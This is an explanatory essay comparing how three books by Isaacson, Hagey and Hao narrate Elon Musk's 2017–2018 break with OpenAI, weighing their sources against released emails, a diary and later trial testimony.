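# How Isaacson, Hagey and Hao tell the story of Elon Musk's break with OpenAI in 2017–2018

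## The 2017–2018 dispute and the three books

OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Elon Musk, who ran the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, co-founded it and gave it tens of millions of dollars. In the summer and autumn of 2017, Musk and three other founders negotiated over a for-profit company to carry the work forward, but could not agree on who would own and run it. Musk left the board in February 2018 and sued six years later.

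Walter Isaacson's *Elon Musk* (2023), Keach Hagey's *The Optimist* (2025) and Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025) all narrate this split. The three writers spoke to different people and wrote at different times. The timing matters especially here because the founders' private emails, a diary and sworn testimony became public in stages between 2024 and 2026.

### The people in 2017

When OpenAI (2015) announced its launch, it named Musk and Sam Altman as co-chairs. Altman also ran Y Combinator, which funds and coaches very young companies. Greg Brockman, previously chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, took the same post at OpenAI. Ilya Sutskever, a machine-learning researcher from Google, was research director. The announcement didn't name a chief executive, and Altman became chief executive in 2019.

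Shivon Zilis, who had worked in venture capital, became an informal adviser to OpenAI in 2016. By the time of the dispute she was working for Tesla and for Neuralink, Musk's brain-implant company, and she carried messages between Musk and the other founders. California Insider, reporting on her testimony in 2026, described founders who used her to catch Musk "in a good headspace". Much of what each side knew about the other's intentions therefore came through someone who worked for Musk's companies. She later had four children with Musk, sat on OpenAI's board, and was for a time a plaintiff in his lawsuit. Coverage of the trial says she served on the board from 2020 to 2023, but OpenAI listed her as a director in March 2019.

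### Why a nonprofit wanted billions

Musk started a laboratory because of Google. In January 2014 Google announced that it was buying DeepMind, an AI company whose co-founder Demis Hassabis had first warned Musk about the technology's dangers. In *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, an excerpt from his biography published in Time magazine, Isaacson (2023) describes how Musk tried to raise the money to stop the sale, failed, and eventually turned to Altman. Musk was still worried after OpenAI was founded, and in a February 2016 message quoted by The Decoder, he told Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress".

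The founders made OpenAI a nonprofit as part of their response to Google. At the launch, they promised research "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" and said they would encourage researchers to publish. Their backers had committed $1 billion, and OpenAI expected to spend a tiny fraction of it over the next few years.

That expectation lasted about eighteen months. By June 2017 Sutskever was telling Musk, in emails that OpenAI (2024) later released, that progress depended on compute, the computing power needed to train AI models. He argued that in the past, a laboratory with many graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most of the training) could run more experiments than its rivals but could not run a larger one quickly, so a university group could still compete with Google. Researchers had now learned to join hundreds of GPUs in a single run, so they could run an experiment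 a hundred times bigger in about the same time. Sutskever estimated that the smallest competitive cluster had grown by a factor of 10 to 100. OpenAI was then training a program to play the video game Dota 2, and each experiment used more than a thousand processor cores, even for a simplified version with one player on each side.

On 12 July Sutskever estimated the costs. OpenAI had 600 GPUs and wanted 5,000, which would cost at most $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run over the following year. By his estimate, Google Brain, Google's other AI group, already had about 100,000. Donors could have covered OpenAI's request, but Sutskever expected hardware spending to grow exponentially every year afterwards. He estimated that it would cost under $10 billion to reach OpenAI's stated goal of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches or exceeds people at most valuable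 work.

Donations never came near such sums. Between 2016 and 2020 the nonprofit received about $133.2 million, according to tax filings that OpenAI (2025) cited in a court motion. That is a little over one per cent of Sutskever's $10 billion and a small part of the $1 billion that the backers had announced. Both sides in the later lawsuit agree on the basic problem. Musk's lawyers, in a passage that OpenAI quotes in *The truth Elon left out* (2026), wrote that the founders became concerned in 2017 that AGI would take more money than a nonprofit could raise from donations.

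### What a for-profit company would change

Very few people will give away billions, but investors will put that much into a company that may repay them. Fortune (2025) explained OpenAI's later deal with Microsoft this way, saying that OpenAI created a for-profit entity so that it could offer Microsoft and other backers the financial return they wanted.

Taking that money changes who is in charge. A nonprofit corporation has no shares and so no owners. Its board of directors controls it, and even a donor who supplies half the budget gets no extra votes. A for-profit company has shareholders, who have a claim on the profits and normally elect the directors, and the directors appoint the chief executive. The founders now had to decide how to divide the shares and board seats, which they had been able to leave open in 2015. They also had to choose a chief executive, and both Musk and Altman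 wanted the job, according to *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*, an Associated Press report carried by ABC News.

This quarrel about equity mattered more than it would have in most young companies because the founders believed that whoever controlled OpenAI might one day control AGI. Musk told Isaacson that they had started OpenAI to have a version of AI "not controlled by any one person or corporation".

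The founders discussed a public benefit corporation ("B-corp" in their notes), a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a stated public purpose. OpenAI's for-profit arm has had this form since October 2025. OpenAI says that, unlike a conventional structure, this form requires the company to advance its mission and consider the interests of all its stakeholders. But such a company still has shareholders, and its stated purpose does not determine which of them has the most votes, so the founders could like the idea of a B-corp and still fall out over it.

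Musk also proposed making OpenAI part of Tesla, his car company. This would have tied the laboratory to a large business that he already ran and that could raise capital.

In March 2019, a year after Musk left, OpenAI settled on what it called a "capped-profit" company. It limited the first investors' returns to 100 times their investment, so $10 million could return at most $1 billion, and anything above the limit would go to the nonprofit (OpenAI, 2019). The nonprofit's board, rather than the investors, kept control of the company, and only a minority of the board's members could hold a financial stake at a time.

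### The sequence of events

The outline is not in dispute.

- On 11 December 2015 OpenAI announced itself as a nonprofit.
- From July to September 2017 Musk, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever discussed a for-profit company. Musk's wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation on 15 September, and Musk broke off the talks on 20 September.
- In the months that followed, Musk made the Tesla proposal and the other founders turned it down.
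- On 20 February 2018 OpenAI announced that Musk would leave the board. His resignation took effect the next day.
- On 11 March 2019 OpenAI announced the capped-profit company, and in July Microsoft invested $1 billion in it.
- On 29 February 2024 Musk sued in a state court. He dropped that suit in June and filed another in federal court on 5 August.
- On 27 April 2026 the federal case went to trial in Oakland, California. On 18 May, the Associated Press (2026) reported, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims.

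The arguments are about what each founder wanted from the 2017 negotiations, why the talks failed, and to what extent Musk chose to leave.

### The explanation of February 2018

OpenAI publicly explained Musk's departure in two sentences of a post welcoming new donors. OpenAI (2018) wrote that he would leave the board but would "continue to donate and advise the organization", and that, with Tesla focusing more on AI, the move would "eliminate a potential future conflict". Brockman, Sutskever, Altman and Holden Karnofsky remained as directors. Huddleston (2018) reported the explanation in Fortune the next day, in *Elon Musk Is Leaving the Board of an AI Safety Group*.

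The conflict between Tesla and OpenAI was real. Tesla was building software for self-driving cars, needed the same kind of researchers as OpenAI, and had already hired Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding scientists. But explaining Musk's departure by this conflict alone left out the whole negotiation.

A fuller version reached the public in March 2023, before any of the three books. *The secret history of Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and OpenAI* (2023), for which the news site Semafor spoke to eight people who knew the story, described a power struggle. Musk had told Altman that OpenAI was fatally behind Google and had offered to take it over, the other founders had refused, and Musk's payments had stopped after he left. According to the article, few people at OpenAI had believed the official reason. The fight over control was therefore already public knowledge when Isaacson's biography came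 out six months later, leaving the books to add detail, motive and evidence.

### The books and the order of the documents

Simon & Schuster published Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* in September 2023. OpenAI is one of many topics in the book. Isaacson, a history professor at Tulane University and a former editor of Time, based the book on close access to Musk.

Hagey's *The Optimist*, published by Norton in 2025, is a biography of Altman. Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, interviewed him for the book, and Publishers Weekly's review credits her with showing how Altman outmanoeuvred Musk.

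*Empire of AI*, also published in 2025, is a critical history of OpenAI and of the data, labour, energy and water that the AI industry consumes. Hao has covered the company since 2019. According to Penguin Random House's page for the book, she at first thought of OpenAI's people as "the good guys" but came to a much darker view.

Isaacson published before any of the founders' emails were public. OpenAI (2024) posted the first few on 5 March 2024, days after Musk's first lawsuit, to support its side. More emerged through the federal case later that year, and OpenAI posted a much larger set, with its own timeline, on 13 December. Hagey's and Hao's books followed within months, when the record still had large gaps. As late as October 2025, the public copy of OpenAI's court motion had blanks where its lawyers discussed the 2017 negotiations. Brockman's private diary became public only in January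 2026. Musk's lawyers quoted extracts from it, and so did the judge in the ruling that sent the case to trial, as Bloomberg Government reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. OpenAI responded on 16 January with longer passages. The founders testified to a jury in the spring.

This order affects how much a match between a book and a document proves. Where Isaacson's account matches an email released in 2024, he must have learned the fact from a person or from papers shown to him privately, so the email is a real check on his reporting. Where the two differ, the difference may reflect whom he listened to. A match between Hagey or Hao and the same email proves much less, since either could have read it on OpenAI's website. Their own contribution has to lie mainly in what the emails could not supply, such as conversations that nobody wrote down, or what Altman,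 Brockman and Sutskever told one another when Musk was not copied in. The best test of that material is the diary and the testimony, which were not public when the two books went on sale.

Publishers usually finalize a text months before publication, so the December 2024 emails may have come too late for some chapters of the 2025 books, but there was plenty of time to use the March 2024 batch. The lawsuit may also have affected the interviews. Isaacson finished before any litigation began, although Musk was by then attacking OpenAI in public and starting a rival, xAI. Anyone who spoke to Hagey or Hao after February 2024 knew that a court might consider the same events.

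Semafor's article illustrates how much the documents can correct. Its eight well-placed sources had the gist of the story right, but they said that Musk had contributed $100 million. A year later, OpenAI put the figure at less than $45 million, and the Associated Press gave it as $38 million after the trial. The article also placed Musk's bid to run OpenAI in early 2018, but the emails show him insisting on initial control of the new company in September 2017.

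The documents have their own weakness because the two sides of a lawsuit selected them. OpenAI chose which emails to post and blacked out parts of them. Musk's lawyers first chose extracts from the diary, and OpenAI then published fuller ones, also with cuts, to rebut that selection.

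## Walter Isaacson's account, built on access to Musk

Isaacson set two conditions before he started on the biography. He told Apple News that he didn't want to write from "a few interviews" and had asked to be at Musk's side for two years. He also required that Musk have no control over the book and not read it in advance. Musk agreed to both conditions.

### Two years at Musk's side

Isaacson sat in on Musk's meetings, followed him around factories and rocket launch pads, and questioned people who knew him well. He describes long conversations with Musk's father and with John McNeill, a former president of Tesla, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Walter Isaacson*. He also quotes Hassabis and Altman for the OpenAI story.

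Isaacson took on the book before Musk bought Twitter, as the interviewer notes in PBS's *Walter Isaacson* (2023), and finished it in the summer of 2023. He saw the Twitter takeover and the founding of xAI as they happened. But Musk had left OpenAI's board roughly three years before Isaacson began following him, so Isaacson had to reconstruct the split from what people remembered or chose to show him.

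Zilis was one of the people Isaacson could talk to. In March 2023 Musk texted Isaacson that he had important things to discuss "in person", and Isaacson found him at Zilis's house in Austin, Texas. Musk and Zilis sat barefoot on the patio with their twins while Musk explained why he was starting an AI company. Isaacson introduces Zilis as Musk's "intellectual companion" on AI since the founding of OpenAI. She had also followed the 2017 negotiations closely, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes notes she sent Musk about them at the time. News that she had left OpenAI's board also came out in March 2023. She could have told Isaacson a good deal about both sides, although she was hardly neutral by then. In the excerpt published in Time, he quotes her only on Musk's long silences, which she called "batch processing".

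The Austin visit also shows a limit to Isaacson's independence. Musk couldn't edit the book, but he could decide whether some of his own words went into it. He asked Isaacson to leave his phone in the house, in case someone used it to listen in, and only later agreed that Isaacson could use what Musk had said about AI.

Isaacson's access gave him good evidence of what Musk believed and felt. He often heard Musk lecture engineers about the need to reach Mars. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that he at first suspected a pep talk, but decided "on the 20th time" that Musk meant it. He counts safe AI, like reaching Mars, among Musk's three great missions. He also saw how Musk felt about the split years later. Musk went into "demon mode", Isaacson's term for Musk's coldest and angriest moods, whenever he spoke of feeling betrayed by Altman, according to Webull's *Elon Musk's Biographer Explains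 How Sam Altman Triggered Elon's 'Demon Mode'*, a report of a television interview in April 2026.

None of this settles what Musk wanted in 2017. Someone who sincerely fears AI may want to keep any one person from controlling it, or may want to control it himself because he trusts nobody else. Musk also could not tell Isaacson what Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had agreed in his absence. He knew they had refused him, but he could only guess how they had reached that decision.

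Long closeness to a subject can also affect a writer's judgement. Casey Newton, who had covered the Twitter takeover in depth, wrote in Platformer's *Nine wild details from the new Elon Musk biography* that Isaacson's view of it "skews much closer to Musk's" than his own, especially in portraying the old Twitter as a kind of adult day-care centre. He added that readers looking for evidence of Musk's mistakes at Twitter would find plenty. Newton was writing about Twitter, but Musk had also come to resent OpenAI by the time he described it to Isaacson.

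After publication, Isaacson corrected a passage that said Musk had switched off Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, near Crimea during a Ukrainian attack. He told GeekWire that Musk had in fact refused to switch it on. The mistake has no bearing on Musk's split with OpenAI.

### The break as Isaacson tells it

In the Time excerpt, Isaacson covers the break in three sentences. He dates it to 2018 and attributes it to Musk's "determination to develop artificial-intelligence capabilities at his own companies". Musk wanted Tesla to absorb OpenAI and tried to persuade Altman. The OpenAI team rejected the idea, and Altman "stepped in as president of the lab" and started a for-profit arm, which raised money from Microsoft and others.

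Isaacson gave the same motive when he spoke to GeekWire. He said OpenAI had its "ups and downs", but Musk eventually decided that he had to do AI "on his own at Tesla" and broke with Altman.

In Isaacson's account, the dispute is mostly about where to build AI. Musk needs his cars to learn to drive, and he wants OpenAI, the best laboratory he knows of, to work on them. When OpenAI declines, he does the work himself. The three sentences do not mention who would control AGI, a question that had worried the founders since 2015.

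Isaacson also places the for-profit company after the break and attributes it to Altman. That is correct for the company OpenAI formed in March 2019. But the excerpt gives no hint that Musk had taken part in talks about a for-profit company before he left, as OpenAI says he did in 2017. If Altman thought of the company only after Musk had gone, Musk's later complaint looks like that of a donor whose charity became a business behind his back. If Musk had already negotiated over such a company himself, he could still object to the form it took or to who ran it, but not so easily to the idea.

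The excerpt is loose about cause and effect too. Isaacson writes that after the refusal, Musk "decided to forge ahead" with rival AI teams, whose projects included Neuralink, the humanlike robot Optimus and Dojo, a supercomputer for learning from video. In this telling, Musk's wish to build AI at his own companies both causes the break and results from it. But Neuralink already existed in 2017, when Zilis was working there. Isaacson compresses several years into a few lines, so his order of events is weak evidence about what came first.

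### What the full book adds

Business Today's *Elon Musk wanted to merge OpenAI and Tesla in 2018* (2023), a news summary of the biography, includes two points missing from the Time excerpt.

In Isaacson's account, Musk thought OpenAI was falling behind Google, so he could see the Tesla proposal as a way to rescue OpenAI as well as a gain for Tesla. This worry also fits what he had told Brockman in 2016 about the stress DeepMind caused him.

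Musk also hired Karpathy, a specialist in computer vision, away from OpenAI. Altman told Isaacson that OpenAI had realised Tesla "was going to become an AI company" and would compete for the same people. He said the hiring "pissed some of our team off", but he "fully understood what was happening".

Karpathy became Tesla's director of AI in June 2017, according to WordDisk's *Andrej Karpathy*. The talks about a for-profit company began the next month, but Business Today mentions the hiring after its account of the break, which makes it look like part of Musk's response to the refusal. OpenAI says that in early 2017 Musk asked it to send a team to help fix Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance software. By its account, Karpathy, Sutskever, Brockman and a colleague, Scott Gray, spent significant time on it, and Musk then recruited Karpathy. Musk testified in 2026 that he hadn't asked Karpathy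 to leave and had hired him only after Karpathy said he was going. In both accounts, Musk was co-chair of OpenAI when he hired Karpathy, one of its founding scientists.

The conflict of interest that OpenAI announced in February 2018 was therefore already at least eight months old. It can explain why Musk's position had become awkward, but not why he left when he did.

Neither the Time excerpt nor Business Today's summary mentions the 2017 negotiations, the public benefit corporation or the contest for chief executive. The book may still cover them, since Time dropped other parts of the OpenAI story. *How Elon Musk lost a friend over AI* (Thier, 2023) draws on the book for Musk's falling-out with Larry Page, Google's co-founder, who had been a close friend. Page "refused to hang out" with Musk after Musk hired Sutskever away from Google for OpenAI. The Time excerpt includes the two men's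 arguments about AI but not the end of their friendship. OpenAI later lost a researcher of its own, Karpathy, to Musk.

### The meeting at Twitter in February 2023

Isaacson's most detailed scene between Musk and Altman takes place five years after the split. In February 2023 Musk invited Altman, or perhaps "summoned" him, as Isaacson puts it, to Twitter, which Musk then owned, and told him to bring OpenAI's founding documents. Musk demanded that Altman justify how he could legally turn a donor-funded nonprofit into a for-profit company that could make millions. Altman tried to show that it was all legitimate and said he held no shares and was not cashing in. He also offered Musk shares in the new company, which Musk declined.

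Isaacson then describes "a barrage of attacks" by Musk on OpenAI, two of which Semafor quotes. On 17 February Musk tweeted that OpenAI had become a "maximum-profit company effectively controlled by Microsoft". On 15 March he publicly raised the question from the meeting about OpenAI's change of structure: "If this is legal, why doesn't everyone do it?"

Evidence from the 2026 trial makes Musk's reaction look less sudden than it does in Isaacson's scene, where he seems to have just discovered what became of his charity and refuses on principle to profit from it. *What’s going on here this is a bait and switch*, an update from the courtroom, describes texts from around 2022, when Musk learned of a planned $10 billion investment by Microsoft. Musk wrote that OpenAI's $20 billion valuation disturbed him because he had provided almost all of its early funding. Altman replied, "I agree this feels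 bad", but reminded him that OpenAI had offered him equity when it set up the capped-profit company, and said that the offer still stood. So at the Twitter meeting Musk turned down equity that Altman had already offered him at least twice.

Altman has also given a less principled reason for Musk's refusal in 2019. According to The American Bazaar, he testified that Musk could have invested in the for-profit company when it formed but turned the chance down, having decided to put money only into start-ups that he controlled. Altman was a defendant recalling past events, and investing is not quite the same as accepting an offer of equity. Still, either principle or a desire for control could explain Musk's answer in February 2023, and the excerpt doesn't show which.

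The two men also texted that month. *The fate of civilization is at stake* (Internal Tech Emails, 2026) reproduces messages from 18 February in which Altman called Musk "my hero", said that OpenAI would not have happened without him, and told him how much the public attacks hurt. Musk apologised for the hurt but added that "the fate of civilization is at stake." Altman asked what OpenAI should do differently and promised to make sure its recruiting didn't harm Tesla. The texts support Isaacson's description of Altman as "pained" by the attacks. They also fit his belief that Musk was sincere, at least in that Musk talked the same way in private as in public.

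Altman's 2023 comments about Musk mix irritation with praise. The best-known one in the excerpt, "He's a jerk", comes from an interview with the journalist Kara Swisher, in which Altman went on to say that Musk "does really care" and was very stressed about humanity's future. Isaacson adds that Altman thought Musk had not looked hard enough at how complex AI safety is. Fortune (2023) reported that, in the week before the biography came out, Altman told a podcast that Musk had been "a talent magnet and attention magnet" for the young OpenAI and had "superpowers", though he gave no examples.

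Some of this warmth was probably diplomatic. On 9 February 2023, in another message listed by Internal Tech Emails, Altman asked whether it would be a "good idea for me to tweet something nice about Elon". He was trying to calm a rich and very public critic in the year that Isaacson finished the book. Altman's mild remark about Karpathy, that he "fully understood", may have been part of that effort, so it isn't reliable evidence of the mood inside OpenAI in 2017.

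### What Semafor had already reported

Six months before the biography appeared, Semafor reported that Musk had offered to run OpenAI, that the other founders had refused and that he had stopped funding it. Its article described Tesla as a rival for staff and did not mention a merger. Isaacson's main addition to the public story was the proposal to merge OpenAI with Tesla. The trade press treated it as news, and Teslarati's *Before xAI, Elon Musk had hopes for OpenAI at Tesla* led with it. Isaacson also added the Twitter meeting and Altman's comment on Karpathy.

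The events in the two accounts are compatible. Musk ran Tesla, so a merger would have put him in charge of OpenAI, and he could have suggested both a takeover and a merger within a few months. But the accounts give different reasons for the break. Semafor's sources described a power struggle in which Brockman and others at OpenAI opposed a takeover by Musk, and Altman, who added the title of president in 2018, won. In the excerpt, Altman also becomes president, but after a disagreement about Tesla.

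Isaacson and Semafor also differ about money. According to Semafor, Musk had promised roughly $1 billion over several years, and when his payments stopped, the nonprofit could not afford to train AI models on supercomputers. In the autumn after he left, its staff saw that training would cost even more, because they were turning to the transformer, a Google design that kept improving as researchers fed it more data. OpenAI then created the for-profit company in March 2019. In this account, Musk's withdrawal helped to create the company he later attacked. Isaacson omits the lost donations from his three sentences, so Altman seems to start a for-profit arm simply because he is now in charge.

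Semafor reported that Musk explained his departure in a speech at OpenAI's offices, mainly citing the conflict of interest with Tesla. Isaacson's explanation, that Musk wanted to develop AI at his own companies, is a franker version of that speech. Isaacson acknowledges that Musk tried to take OpenAI with him, but still presents Tesla's needs as the cause and treats the struggle for control as secondary. This is roughly what one would expect from a biographer who heard the story largely from Musk.

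Isaacson has an advantage over Semafor in sourcing. He could question both men and quote them by name. Semafor relied on unnamed sources, and OpenAI declined to comment to it while Musk did not reply. Isaacson's account does not always flatter Musk. Semafor's reporter thought OpenAI's success without Musk "can only sting more" because Musk had chosen to walk away. Isaacson, after two years at Musk's side, likewise wrote that Musk resented being "left out" of a laboratory that he had helped to start and pay for.

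## Keach Hagey's and Karen Hao's accounts, built on interviews around OpenAI

Hagey and Hao heard about the break mostly from people around OpenAI, while Isaacson heard about it mostly from Musk. They give Altman a much larger part than Isaacson does. In both their books, Musk loses because Altman talks his colleagues out of accepting him.

### How the two writers reported the story

Hagey's book grew out of a profile of Altman that she and Berber Jin wrote for the Wall Street Journal in spring 2023, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Sam Altman Has Some Unfinished Business*. *The Optimist, by Keach Hagey*, an unofficial chapter-by-chapter summary on Pedro Doria's wiki, describes two of her meetings with Altman. They first talked at OpenAI's offices, early in the excitement over ChatGPT, and met again in New York after the board had fired and reinstated him in November 2023. Altman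 objected to the idea of a biography because he disliked seeing one person credited with what many had achieved, but he still spoke to her.

Her other interviews were with Altman's family, friends, teachers, mentors, co-founders and colleagues. The OpEx Society's description of the book gives the total as more than 250, and Norton's British page gives it as "more than two hundred". The interviews had to cover Altman's whole life, from his childhood in St. Louis to his failed first company and his years at Y Combinator, so only some of them can have dealt with 2017.

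Hao had briefly worked in the tech industry and was already critical of it when she began covering AI for MIT Technology Review in 2018. After studying mechanical engineering at MIT, she joined a start-up meant to fight climate change. A few months later, its board fired the chief executive because the company wasn't making money. She said in *AI Whistleblower*, a March 2026 interview on the podcast The Diary Of CEO, that this made her doubt whether Silicon Valley could solve problems that aren't profitable to solve.

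Hao said she did over 300 interviews for the book with more than 250 people, including over 90 current or former OpenAI employees and executives. She did not interview Altman, as Inskeep (2025) noted on NPR in *Journalist Karen Hao discusses her book Empire of AI*. OpenAI declined to cooperate, and Musk did not answer her.

OpenAI had been friendlier to Hao at first. According to the same wiki's summary of *Empire of AI*, when she visited its San Francisco office in August 2019, Brockman told her that no journalist had ever had so much access. She interviewed Brockman and Sutskever, two of the four people in the 2017 negotiations, about eighteen months after Musk left. But some floors were closed to her, and she later learned that OpenAI had warned staff not to speak to her outside approved channels and had given her photograph to its security team. In her article, published in February 2020,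 she argued that OpenAI did not operate in the way people imagined. The article gave Musk something to use against OpenAI, and he publicly criticised the company for not being open enough, three years before he called Altman to the meeting at Twitter. Altman told staff that the article had found a real problem, but he concentrated on improving the company's message and finding out who had talked.

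Hagey could ask Altman to respond to a rival's version of events, an advantage because much of the story concerns what he wanted and whom he persuaded. But when she asked him how turning OpenAI into a for-profit company fitted with its original aim of avoiding an AI arms race, he mostly equivocated, according to Publishers Weekly. He was also describing a contest he had won against Musk, who was by then attacking him in public.

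Hao could not interview Altman, but she didn't depend on his goodwill either. She interviewed more than ninety people from OpenAI, so she could check their memories against one another and hear from employees who had left unhappy. Comparing accounts works better for events that many of them saw, such as Altman's firing in 2023, than for the split. Only four founders took part in the 2017 negotiations, so most of her OpenAI sources can only have heard about the talks from one of the four or someone close to them.

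In November 2025 Hao corrected a passage of her book about water use, which has nothing to do with the split.

### Hagey's version: a takeover that Altman stopped

In Hagey's account, Musk and Altman, who both later wanted to run OpenAI, were not there very much in its first years. Brockman and Sutskever built the laboratory, at first in Brockman's apartment, where Brockman organised the research and washed the cups. Altman was running Y Combinator and side projects that included experiments with a universal basic income. After Donald Trump's election in 2016, he also thought about standing for governor of California.

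The research went badly at first. According to Pedro Doria's wiki, OpenAI tried to build a program that could operate any computer through the screen, mouse and keyboard, as a person does. It failed, and more compute could not fix it. Meanwhile, in 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Musk reacted by telling OpenAI to pay whatever it took to hire the best people. Brockman and Sutskever began estimating how much compute they would need to approach the scale of a human brain.

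Audioboom, describing a radio interview with Hagey, connects this need for compute to the split. As OpenAI grew, it moved towards a for-profit structure, which led to a power struggle, and Musk left. In another interview listed by Audioboom, Hagey discussed Musk's failed attempts to take control of OpenAI or merge it with Tesla. She therefore includes both the bid for control that Semafor had reported and the merger at the centre of Isaacson's account.

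According to Publishers Weekly, Altman then defeated Musk's "attempted takeover" by persuading members of the board that Musk would be too difficult to work with. The reviewer treats the episode as one of the best pieces of reporting in the book.

"Board members" may include more people than Musk's fellow negotiators. Holden Karnofsky had joined the board after Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with the risks of advanced AI, gave OpenAI $30 million. Altman may have made his case to Karnofsky as well, but he most needed Brockman and Sutskever, who were negotiating with Musk and ran the laboratory he wanted to lead.

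Calling Musk's bid a takeover also suggests that OpenAI belonged to other people, but legally it was a nonprofit without owners. Musk was a co-chair and had paid for much of its work, so he could reasonably think he had as good a claim as Altman to lead the new company. Whether he was trying to seize OpenAI or seeking an open position depends partly on what the other founders had been prepared to give him, which Hao describes more specifically.

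### Hao's version: Musk was the first choice

Hao starts with compute too. According to Christopher Wink's notes on *Empire of AI*, she breaks it down into the speed of each chip, the number of chips and how long they run. Brockman used the name "OpenAI's Law" for the idea that the compute behind the leading AI systems would have to keep growing extraordinarily fast.

Hao said in her interview with The Diary Of A CEO that Brockman and Sutskever then decided OpenAI needed a for-profit company, and they had to choose its chief executive. They first chose Musk over Altman, the other candidate.

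Altman then went to Brockman privately. They had been friends for years, and Altman was an early supporter of Stripe, the company where Brockman made his name. As Hao tells it, Altman asked whether it wouldn't be "a little bit dangerous" to have Musk in charge. Musk was famous and under many kinds of pressure. Other people might threaten him, and he might behave erratically. If OpenAI succeeded, he would control an extremely powerful technology.

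Brockman was convinced and took the argument to Sutskever, who came to agree that they should not give Musk so much power. Both men now wanted Altman as chief executive. Hao paraphrases Musk's response as "if I'm not CEO, I'm out."

In this version, Musk nearly got the job with the support of the two people who ran the laboratory, but Altman privately got the decision reversed. Hao told the interviewer that Musk had been "muscled out a little bit", which is an understatement if her account of the appeal is right.

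Hao did not mention Tesla in this part of the interview, but the proposal is in her book. According to the wiki's summary, Musk argued that OpenAI could stand up to Google only as part of Tesla. Blinkist's *Empire of AI Book Summary* places this argument during the contest for chief executive and presents Altman's appeal as the reply to it. But Musk made the Tesla proposal after the talks about a separate company had ended, so it was a second attempt after Brockman and Sutskever had already refused him. In condensing the book, the Blinkist summary may have combined the two episodes, as Hao did when she went straight from the choice of Altman to Musk's departure months later.

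### What the interviews added

Much of this was available without interviews, in the published emails and in reporting by Semafor and Isaacson. For example, OpenAI had released Musk's reply of 13 June 2017, in which he wanted to find "the least expensive way to ensure compute power is not a constraint".

When Hao told the story to The Diary Of A CEO, she credited the emails from the lawsuit with showing that Brockman and Sutskever first chose Musk. She claimed only Altman's private appeal as her own discovery ("through my reporting, I discovered"). Semafor's sources had described Brockman as an opponent of Musk's takeover, which was true at the end of the contest, and Hao's account of the appeal explains how he became one.

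Hao's evidence for Altman's appeal to Brockman is hard to judge from outside. Only Altman and Brockman certainly knew what was said, and Altman did not give her an interview. She may have heard it from Brockman, from someone either man told, or from someone who saw a message about it. When she repeats the argument on a podcast more than eight years later, she is using her own words, so they are not a record of what Altman said. Blinkist puts "erratic" in quotation marks as Altman's description of Musk, so at least that word is probably in the book.

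Hagey's account gives some support to Hao's. Both concluded that Altman had persuaded others to reject Musk, although Hagey had access to Altman and Hao did not. If Hao had relied only on people with a grudge against Altman, Hagey, who heard his side, would probably have told the story differently. But Hagey interviewed OpenAI co-founders and Hao spoke to many of the company's executives, so both accounts may come from the same one or two people.

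It is also easier to establish that Altman made the appeal than that it changed the result. Brockman and Sutskever had spent weeks negotiating with Musk over shares and control, and they could have become worried about him on their own. If Altman only put into words a doubt they already had, he might still have been credited or blamed for it afterwards. Hao says without qualification that the appeal convinced Brockman. Only Brockman could know whether his doubts came before the appeal, and even he might not remember accurately.

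Hagey and Hao also describe Altman's argument differently. In Hagey's account, Musk is "too difficult to work with", a complaint about a colleague that could arise at any company. In Hao's, Altman warned Brockman that they were about to give one person control of AGI, which OpenAI existed to prevent. That is a much better argument to use on people who had given up well-paid jobs for the mission. It also raises an obvious question about Altman, who was proposing himself for the same position.

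Altman may well have used both arguments, since someone who cannot work with others is also hard for them to restrain. If he won by arguing that Musk was hard to work with, the episode looks like an ordinary office quarrel. But if he won by arguing that Musk would be hard to restrain, he was appealing to OpenAI's founding principle, and people could later hold him to it.

### After Musk had gone

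Hao follows the consequences further than Isaacson does in his few sentences. In her account, OpenAI had a leader after Musk's departure but not enough money for its plans. It sought publicity, partly through its Dota 2 matches, published a charter in April 2018, and then designed the capped-profit company.

Altman began courting Microsoft. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, saw the possibilities, but Bill Gates, its co-founder, was unmoved by robots and video games. A demonstration of GPT-2, an early OpenAI program that could write fairly coherent text, persuaded Gates to support Microsoft's July 2019 investment, according to Wink's notes.

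In Hao's account, unlike Isaacson's Time excerpt, the founders agree that they need a for-profit company before they disagree about who should run it. OpenAI would quite possibly have become a commercial business under Musk too, though it would have been very unlikely to turn to Microsoft if Tesla had owned it.

Hao also reports that Altman secretly had OpenAI's office searched for listening devices that Musk might have left behind, even though Musk was officially going to keep advising OpenAI. The search is good evidence of how little Altman trusted Musk by then, but it doesn't show that Musk had bugged the office. Musk seems to have had similar fears, judging by the precautions he took with Isaacson's phone.

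### Two judgements of Altman

In Hao's account, when Altman told Brockman in 2017 that Musk was dangerous, he was repeating something he had done to Musk two years earlier. In 2015, when he wanted Musk as a co-founder, Altman published a blog post that called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat" to humanity's continued existence. Hao told The Diary Of A CEO that Altman used Musk's language in the post to appeal to what Musk already believed. She pointed to an aside in which Altman said that other dangers, such as an engineered virus, were more certain to happen. Until then, she said, Altman had talked only about viruses, so he had to reconcile his old fear with the new one.

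Hagey traces Altman's interest in AI further back. As Pedro Doria's wiki summarises it, he discussed DeepMind's progress with the investor Peter Thiel and wrote in 2014 that AI might become the most important technological development of all. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, about machines that escape human control, also strongly influenced him. By this account, he had his own reasons to be afraid by the time he wrote the post. Hagey's evidence does not refute Hao's, because calling a technology important is different from calling it a mortal danger, but it weakens an argument that rests on similar wording. Altman and Musk also had dinner together regularly and talked about AI, which could explain why they sounded alike.

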